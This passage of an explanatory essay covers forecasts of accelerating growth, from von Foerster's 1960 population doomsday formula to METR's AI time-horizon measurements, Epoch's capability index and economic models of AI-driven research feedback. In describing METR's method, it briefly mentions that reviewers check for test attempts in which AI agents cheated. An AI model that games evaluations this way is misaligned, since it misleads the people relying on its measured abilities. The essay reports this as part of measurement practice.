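Modis replied that the cascade is itself bounded by a larger S-curve. He thought the smaller curves lengthen until the midpoint of the larger curve and then shorten, so one could use their lengths to locate the larger curve. He applied this to Microsoft Windows, treating Windows XP as the longest-lived version and therefore the midpoint, and expected the whole process to end by the late 2020s. But Windows 11 came more than six years after Windows 10, a longer gap than the one after XP.

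He is surely right that a larger ceiling exists, but nobody can tell early on where it is, for the same reason that nobody can with the smaller curves. The logistic curve Modis fitted to world population from 1900 to 2009 was already flattening, while the one he fitted to the last 2,000 years had a ceiling of 1,750 billion people, around the year 2700.

### A formula that reached infinity in November 2026

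World population was also the subject of the most famous superexponential forecast. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula in *Science* under which the number of people would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They had fitted it to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

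Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The expression in brackets is the number of years left, so the population roughly doubles each time that number halves. In 1960 the doubling time was a little over 30 years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the doubling time should have fallen to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

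Populations of animals that compete for food grow more slowly as they become crowded, which produces a logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues based their formula on the idea that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population is better at overcoming the limits of its environment. They assumed that the growth rate rises almost in proportion to the population, N. The yearly increase is then roughly proportional to N², which is Sandberg's equation for knowledge with an exponent of about 2.

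The exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke, and the paper gives the date a margin of 5.5 years either way, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). The table compares the formula's population figures with the actual ones, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
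| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

For more than 30 years after publication, the world had more people than the formula predicted. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that population was still ahead of the prediction in 1994, halfway to the supposed doomsday. It fell behind soon afterwards. By late 2026 it was about 8.3 billion and growing by less than 1% a year.

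The trend had broken much earlier. The growth rate peaked at about 2.1% a year in the late 1960s, and by the mid-1970s it was lower than the formula required. But by then the population was so far ahead of the formula that the lead took another 20 years to disappear. Anyone who compared only the totals, as Umpleby's title does, would have missed the change for two decades. The same mistake is possible with any technology that has run ahead of its trend.

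The immediate cause was that people had fewer children. The average fell from 5.3 per woman in 1963 to about 2.2 in 2023. Modis thinks the main reason is that rising living standards gave people other things they would rather do. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the effect on von Foerster's loop, in which more people produced better technology and better technology supported more people. Technology kept improving, but it no longer led to faster population growth. (Alexander adds that AI might revive the loop, if money can buy artificial researchers.)

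The formula was bound to fail eventually. By the end of 2022 it required the population to grow by 25% a year. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the population, so each of them would have needed to have a baby every year, even if nobody died.

Von Foerster and his co-authors knew that the trend could not continue. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues that their paper was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster expected society to control its numbers. Their paper does propose a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat for population.

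The paper also claims that, with the data of their own times, Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These estimates were converging on a date when nothing happened. The margin of 5.5 years measures how precisely the data fix the date if the formula is right, and doesn't account for the possibility that the formula is wrong. Even the date was less certain than it looked, since *End of the world in 2026?*, an online demonstration of the model, gets a reasonably good fit with a doomsday around 2100.

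United Nations demographers did better by forecasting births and deaths separately. In 1958 they expected about 6.3 billion people in 2000, which was very close, although some of their regional errors cancelled out.

### Trends that lasted and trends that stopped

No statistical test can identify in advance which trends will last, but costs can keep falling for a long time if no part of them is fixed. Fuel limits how far the cost of coal power can fall. Farmer and Lafond report that fuel makes up about 40% of that cost, and that the price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. Power stations already turn about a third of coal's energy into electricity, so even a spectacular improvement could only halve the fuel needed. Solar modules had no comparable floor, and their price fell about 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013.

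Trends in the amount of something are less reliable than trends in its cost, because the amount eventually reaches a limit. Farmer and Lafond extended the growth trend of solar energy and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They warned, correctly, that production tends to stray from exponential growth more than cost does. In 2024 solar supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. Meanwhile, the price of modules fell faster than its old trend. An optimistic IEA scenario, by contrast, had solar reaching 16% of electricity in 2050, which now looks much too late.

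A trend also lasts only while people want more of what is growing. Population growth slowed long before food or space ran out, because parents chose smaller families. Modis notes that there is no longer much demand for faster cars or thinner pocket calculators, though engineers could presumably make both. Demand for computing has lasted much longer, partly because people keep finding new uses for it as it becomes cheaper.

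Finally, a trend can continue only if another method is ready when the old one reaches its limit. Chip designers had parallel processing when clock speeds stalled, and oil companies had fracking. Airlines found no way to carry passengers at twice the speed of sound at a price enough of them would pay. Such replacements are much easier to identify in hindsight, and a writer who looks for trends that continued will find plenty. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* objects that many technologies have broken Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and that he doesn't mention them.

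By these standards, some of the trends behind AI can be extended further than others. The price-performance of chips is a cost trend, demand is strong, and new methods have long replaced old ones. But most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending, which is an amount and must eventually reach a limit.

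## How fast is AI ability growing?

Growth in computing is only an indirect guide to growth in AI ability. The most widely quoted measure of ability is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI agent is predicted to complete about half the time. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works for two hours.

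### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. METR collects tasks that a computer can score, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Paid professionals with about five years of relevant experience do the tasks as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours.
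3. The AI model, equipped with tools for acting on a computer, makes six attempts at each task. Reviewers look for attempts in which it cheated and correct the scores.
4. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
5. The time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

The curve in step 4 slopes downwards, because models fail more often on longer tasks. One way to write it is:

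p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the horizon and s sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, p is 50% whatever s is. If h is two hours and s is 1, the model should complete 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but not 99% horizons, because measuring those would take many more tasks, all very short.

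Real results are more uneven than the smooth curve. When OpenAI's GPT-5 had a measured horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each solve one. A typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complex system, where fixing one fault reveals another.

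### From seven months to under four

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. METR did not use a logistic curve because it saw no sign of slowing and so could not estimate a ceiling.

Models soon began to run out of test tasks they couldn't do. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Measured from 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days, but for models released since 2023 the estimate fell from 165 days to 131, or a little over four months.

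Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurements in November with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the main results from The Information: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that AI can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

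| Published | Models or tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3× |
| January 2026 | Models since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9× |
| January 2026 | Models since 2024 | 2.9 months | 17× |
| November 2026 | Longer tasks | 3.6 months | 10× |

The table doesn't clearly show that the doubling time has kept shrinking, though people often quote seven, four and 3.6 months as if it had. Growth since about 2023 has been much faster than before, but in January METR had already measured a doubling time of under three months for the newest models. The choice of starting year affects the estimate as much as the date of publication does.

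The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. With the new collection, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Higher estimates for recent models and lower ones for older models made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and so reflect a slightly different trend.

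On 3 March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape. The correction affected its measurements of individual models, but four months remained the usual figure. In November, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) still gave it as the rate on the older tasks.

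### From a working week to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, 50 times as long as a working week of about 40 hours, so going from week-long to year-long tasks takes about 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50). If each doubling takes 3.6 months, this would take about 20 months, and an AI agent would have even odds of completing a year-long task by the middle of 2028. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, it would take about 40 months, until early 2030.

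Someone who wants an agent to succeed 80% of the time has to wait longer. If s is ⅔, for instance, the 80% horizon is an eighth of the 50% horizon, so it reaches any given length three doublings later, or about 11 months at the recent rate. METR has found very similar trends for the two horizons.

These dates are close enough that forecasters will soon know whether they were right, but the same calculation becomes meaningless long before a generation has passed. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, who together work about 7 trillion hours a year. If horizons start at 40 hours and double every 3.6 months, they exceed that total in about 11 years. It is hard to say what a single task of that length would be, or how anyone could measure the time a human would take to do it.

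The measure may stop being useful much sooner. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on the result of the last. They can share a month's work, since one person can build the checkout page of an online shop while another builds its stock-keeping system. Projects that take years of work almost always consist of smaller pieces.

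If that is true of nearly all long projects, an AI agent that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to do projects of any size, as long as other agents split up the work and keep good records. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely. Dividing a six-month project into parts that people can do without understanding the whole might take two months. But agents are cheap to run and patient, so they can do far more planning and record-keeping than a human team would put up with. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring a task by how long it takes a large team instead of one person.

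### One score from many benchmarks

METR's tasks cover a narrow range of work. Other benchmarks can each distinguish between models for only a short time, because models of different ability all score close to 0% when a test is too hard for them and close to 100% when it is too easy.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains how. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score is:

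score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model two units better scores 88% and a model two units worse scores 12%. Where guessing earns marks, as in multiple-choice tests, scores level off above zero. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores at once, for about 200 models and 40 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as a chain of other models and tests connects them. Chess ratings work in much the same way.

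The index rises along a roughly straight line with one bend, but each fixed increase in the index multiplies a model's *odds* of success on a benchmark by a fixed factor. For example, if equal increases take a model's success rate from 20% to 50% and then to 80%, its odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1 to 4:1, quadrupling each time. Growth in ability is therefore roughly linear when measured by the index and roughly exponential when measured by the odds.

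The line became about twice as steep in mid-to-late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well this speed-up stands up, using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch AI compared eight curves:

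- One was a single straight line.
- Two allowed a change of slope. One of these had separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and the other could bend at whatever date fitted best.
- The other five grew steadily steeper, from a very mild curve to a hyperbolic one.

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to some date, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

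The exception was WeirdML, where a single straight line fit the data best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code for each problem and can't use outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained their models for. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change. The three measures that did speed up all focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

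Several of the steadily steepening curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. This uncertainty matters little in the short run but a great deal later. Suppose the next doubling of the time horizon takes 3.6 months, and each doubling after it is 10% quicker than the one before. Getting from a working week to a working year then takes 16 months, instead of the 20 it would take if the doubling time stayed constant. But the total time for all the doublings is 3.6 ÷ 0.1, or 36 months, so the formula reaches infinity in three years.

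The blogger nostalgebraist argues that the speed-up was a single step rather than a continuing acceleration. In a late 2026 comment in his running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), he breaks the ECI down by company. The speed-up of 2024 was almost entirely OpenAI's, with nothing similar from Anthropic that year. Anthropic's line also became about twice as steep, but in late 2025. This later change attracted attention after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Since each company sped up only once, he suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale training for reasoning later than OpenAI did. If so, the line should not be expected to keep steepening unless someone finds another equally productive method. The data for individual companies are sparse, though, and two changes that look alike can have different causes.

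### Why loss and ability disagree

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss shows a much sharper change. Cotra and Denain calculated that the loss has fallen seven times as fast since February 2026. The loss is the logarithm of "perplexity", which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens (pieces of text) the model is choosing between. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year before February and has fallen by about 14% a year since.

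Pachocki thinks this is the best single guide to AI progress. In his view, a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a vast amount of text, and the later stages of training mostly put it to use. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a long passage in which he expects further transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity between about 0.68 and 0.7, although he doesn't know what they will be. With natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is on average as unsure of the next token as of a coin toss.

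But the loss did not reflect most of the progress between 2023 and 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, a model almost three years older. Meanwhile, the time horizon of OpenAI's models rose about 60-fold, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to more than 3.5 hours for GPT-5. These gains came almost entirely from later training and the switch to reasoning models.

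Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss does not depend on the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, gaining skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

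The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend but the ECI and METR's own index, the MCI, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes an explanation that METR proposed on 5 December, which is that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more output. Loss measures how well a base model predicts each token of an existing text, but a finished model can write thousands of tokens before it answers a test question. If a new model predicts text much better but gains less from thinking at length, its loss could fall quickly while its test scores stay on trend. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

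That explanation doesn't cover why the loss fell so fast. gw's hypothesis, that OpenAI was catching up on two years of delayed work, fits the dates fairly well. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. The loss curve bends in February. The next big improvement came five or six months later, which is enough time for another training run, since outside estimates put the largest runs at three or four months. The hypotheses of gw and METR are compatible, because gw's concerns the cause of the fall and METR's concerns its weak effect on test scores.

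The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but he acknowledges that OpenAI used only a small amount of unseen text. He also mentions a concern about tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. If a model's total loss on a text is 1,000, its loss per token is 1.0 when the tokenizer divides the text into 1,000 tokens and 0.8 when it divides the text into 1,250, although the model predicts the text equally well in both cases. That difference is larger than a year's fall in loss at the new rate.

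OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its figures may not correct for this. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to produce fewer and longer tokens, which are harder to predict. This could have hidden some progress up to 2024 and made the early part of the curve look too flat. The tokenizer change can't explain a bend in 2026, since it happened about two years earlier.

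The same problem prevents a direct comparison between the two companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, which makes their loss per token look better. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would remove that advantage, but the companies would also have to test their models on the same text, and OpenAI tested on its own private code.

A few models from one company over nine months are weak evidence for any long-term forecast. The steady rise of the ECI and the MCI is a better guide to ability, because those indices measure what finished models can do.

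### Few long tasks and estimated human times

Estimates of time horizons become much less precise as models improve. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference equal to about 13 months of progress if time horizons double every 3.6 months.

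The interval is so wide because few tasks were hard enough. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks that should take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on its abilities. The longer tasks METR added in November raise the 16-hour threshold, but a horizon of 40 hours is still a rough estimate.

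Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's January collection, people had completed and timed only five. METR estimated how long the other 26 would take a person.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined how much such uncertainty matters. METR treats each human time as exactly known and averages only the successful attempts. ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons and doubling times, allowing for failed attempts, small numbers of attempts and guessed times. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

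This is expected, because if every human time is too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor as well. On a logarithmic scale, the line shifts up or down without changing its slope. An error of a factor of 2.3 in today's horizon would move the forecast date for a year-long task by 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the recent rate. A 10% change in the doubling time would move it by two months. Both shifts are small compared with the 20 months between the forecasts at the old and recent rates.

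A bias that grows with the length of the task could still change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests, though he could not test it, that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. Their times would then be shorter than the average expert's, especially on long tasks, and horizons would really be growing faster than METR estimates. Overall, METR thinks it probably overestimates how long tasks take, because its testers lack the background that an employee would have. A task that METR lists as two hours is one that a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need much less.

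### Hours, benchmark points and ability

Even perfectly accurate human times would not measure how hard a task is for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on METR's 228 tasks, without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

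In METR's figures, horizons grew even faster after the easy stretch, which suggests that the easy stretch alone doesn't explain the fast growth. The best models crossed most of it between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. Horizons doubled about every 5.7 months in that period, then every 3.7 months up to November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5 hours 20 minutes. Three models are a small sample, but if Fithian is right that the later doublings were harder, ability sped up by more than the horizons alone suggest.

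AI ability has no scale on which equal steps mean equal amounts. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) contrasts benchmark scores with temperature. One degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat, but a benchmark point may not represent the same gain in ability at every score. A rise from 50% to 60% may be trivial while a rise from 89% to 99% requires a far better model, or the reverse. Lewis concludes that claims such as "AI is improving exponentially" or "AI is hitting a wall" have no firm meaning, because the shape of the curve depends on the measure.

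He is right about claims of that sort. The forecast of AI 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030, for example, assumes that a task 5,000 times as long requires 5,000 times the ability. But a forecaster can predict a date without an equal-step scale if they have a measure that has followed a regular path and can locate the predicted event on it. They can predict when an agent will complete a year-long task without knowing whether a one-year horizon represents twice or ten times the ability of a one-week horizon. Locating the event on the measure is still the harder part, as it was for forecasts based on the brain.

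### Work that a computer cannot score

Unlike most work, METR's tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and scored by a program. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests did. In fields outside software, it found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons in everyday use at OpenAI and Google are far shorter than extrapolations from METR's data imply, though horizons in everyday use depend on how companies use AI as well as on what it can do.

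If horizons in another field grow at the same rate but are a thousandth as long, that field lags by ten doublings. The lag is three years at the recent rate, or about six years at seven months per doubling. Neither delay would take a forecast beyond a generation.

AI ability may grow more slowly where no program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell success from failure, so it has improved coding and mathematics most. Choosing a good research question is much harder to train, because people may not find out for months whether the choice was right, and may disagree even then.

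METR included some tasks of this kind in November. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In an open-ended research task earlier in the year, Claude Mythos 5 chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first, although it completed software tasks that every earlier public model METR had tested had failed. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist whom Newsroom America cites, welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results.

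AI judgement may still be improving despite these results, since a model could get steadily better at designing tests for years before METR's staff found one of its designs worth using. But a forecaster can't calculate a doubling time from a count of zero useful designs, so the 3.6-month doubling time doesn't help predict when models will produce the first one.

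## Can AI research by AI make growth faster than exponential?

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

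Research feedback can begin long before anyone builds such a machine. AI that does even part of AI research helps produce better AI, which can then do a larger part. But this feedback doesn't have to cause superexponential growth. Engineers have used computers to design computers for decades, while computing has grown roughly exponentially. Whether the growth rate rises depends on how strong the feedback is.

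### Solomonoff's infinity point

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff turned the idea into equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the price of computing, which he thought halved every four years. He assumed that the pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists, so a community twice as large would halve the price in two years. Once machines could do a scientist's work, anyone could enlarge the community by buying more of them. His model has three parts:

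1. The size of the research community, c, counts people and machines together. It starts at 1, which stands for the human community alone.
2. Each year, spending on AI adds R × x to c, where x is the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community.
3. The growth rate of x is proportional to c. When c is 1, x doubles every four years.

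Cheaper computing buys more artificial scientists, and they make computing cheaper still. Together, the three parts give:

dc/dt = R + 0.087(c² − 1)

The increase depends on the square of c, much as in von Foerster's population formula, so c reaches infinity at a finite date. Solomonoff calculated that this "infinity point" would come after 4.6 years if R is 1, 11.1 years if R is 0.1 and 21.5 years if R is 0.01, so spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long.

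Most of the growth happens at the end. When R is 0.1, the community takes 5.3 years to double, 9.8 years to grow tenfold and 10.9 years to grow a hundredfold. The formula reaches infinity a few weeks later.

Solomonoff considered 0.1 a realistic value. He guessed that hardware as powerful as a brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring that down to $100 million by 2025. Someone who then spent $10 million a year would reach the infinity point in about 2036, if the software was ready. He was much less sure about the software, and thought a general theory of problem solving could take 1 to 50 years.

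He expected growth of at least a hundredfold before the equations stopped applying, not a literal infinity. He worried about the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, since this had always required radically new technologies. He wrote that for those not yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

The model also assumes that twice as many scientists always make progress twice as fast, however much their predecessors have already discovered. This assumption is at least as doubtful as the previous one.

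### How strong the feedback has to be

A formula that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 drops that assumption. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. If A is the quality of AI, measured for example by how efficiently its algorithms use computation, then:

growth rate of A = constant × (research input)^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much the rate of progress rises with more research. If it is below 1, doubling the research less than doubles the rate of progress, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as AI improves.

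If AI does the research, so that research input grows in proportion to A, the growth rate varies as A^(λ−β). Growth is then faster than exponential only if λ is larger than β. (In Sandberg's equation for knowledge, the exponent φ is 1 + λ − β.) The table shows three cases in which A starts at 1 and at first doubles every year.

| λ − β | Growth rate after a tenfold rise in A | A after 5 years | A after 10 years |
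|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 times as high | 368 | infinite (after 7.2 years) |
| 0 | unchanged | 32 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.63 times as high | 14 | 77 |

In Solomonoff's model, λ is 1 and β is 0, so a tenfold rise in A makes the growth rate ten times as high. In the bottom row, machines do all the research and each is better than the last, yet growth keeps slowing. Full automation of research therefore doesn't guarantee an explosion, which is why Cunningham and colleagues reject Good's "unquestionably".

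Automation could still make progress much faster for a while, even if growth then slows. If λ = 0.5 and λ − β = −0.2, a sudden tenfold increase in research input from automation raises the growth rate to 3.2 times its old level, and A must grow about 300-fold before the rate falls back to that level.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence on β comes from computer chips. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that maintaining Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If ideas had stayed as easy to find, that many researchers should have made chips improve much faster, but the pace hardly changed.

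This is weaker evidence against an explosion than it seems. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings. Over the same period, from the early 1970s to the mid-2010s, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of research effort therefore came with about five doublings of transistors, which makes λ about five times as large as β in the formula. If transistors could have done research in proportion to their number, the feedback would have been explosive, but they couldn't, so increasing research effort required hiring more people.

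The return on research into AI algorithms seems to be lower. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of algorithms has roughly tripled each year, while research input (staff and computing) has also roughly tripled. Each doubling of input therefore roughly doubles efficiency, so λ and β are about equal, which is the boundary between growth that speeds up and growth that slows down. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, the return is about twice as high. The available measurements are therefore too imprecise to show which side of the boundary AI is on.

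### Experiments need computers

The calculation so far assumes that AI can supply all the research input, but researchers also have to run experiments, and an AI that thinks ten times as fast does not make those run any faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. Most of the rest went into experiments.

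Economists often represent research input as a product of labour and computing. If the two are equally important, research input is √(labour × computing), so ten times the labour with the same computers gives only 3.2 times the input. This halves the effect of λ, so the growth rate varies as A^(λ/2−β), and progress slows down if λ and β are equal. The limit is stricter if, beyond some point, extra labour can't replace experiments at all. An earlier attempt by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu to measure how well labour and computing substitute for each other was inconclusive.

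OpenAI published figures on its researchers' work in November 2026. Grendel1209 (2026), in the LessWrong thread *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that the researchers' use of AI coding tools had risen about 900% since July and that code per contributor had also risen sharply. Yet the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. This would be expected if computing were the scarce input, but the count is a crude measure because researchers may have been choosing better experiments or running larger ones.

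A narrower bottleneck arises if AI is good at improving only some parts of the system. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computation, and AI cuts the computation needed for one of them to almost nothing. Training becomes only about twice as efficient, and progress stalls until AI can improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt". AI is most likely to help first where a computer can check the result quickly, such as in making existing code run faster. Those gains are limited because code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

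For the same reason, AI could get rapidly better at writing algorithms without becoming much better at most other jobs.

There is also a slower loop that relieves the shortage of computing power. Better AI earns companies more money, which they spend on chips and data. This loop can strengthen the feedback from AI research, but it depends on customers, construction and investors as well as research.

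### A 15% threshold

METR published a note by Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on the economics paper in July 2026, according to its list of *Notes*. The paper itself, by nine authors, gives a way to test whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing. It uses the ECI as its measure of ability. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score.
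2. One doubling of research input buys about one doubling of efficiency.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must therefore make AI useful enough to double research input again.
4. That requires each point to raise research input by about 15%.

One ECI point is a small step, about the difference between Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was little sign that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. To reach the threshold, they would have needed to become about 12 times as productive.

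Even 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and labour is only one input to research. But 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their result suggests that research feedback was not yet self-sustaining, but doesn't settle whether it soon will be.

### What AI already does at Anthropic

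The survey figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* along with other internal data. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company adopted, and in the second quarter the typical engineer contributed eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase still implies researchers were more than twice as productive.

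AI has improved most at tasks where someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

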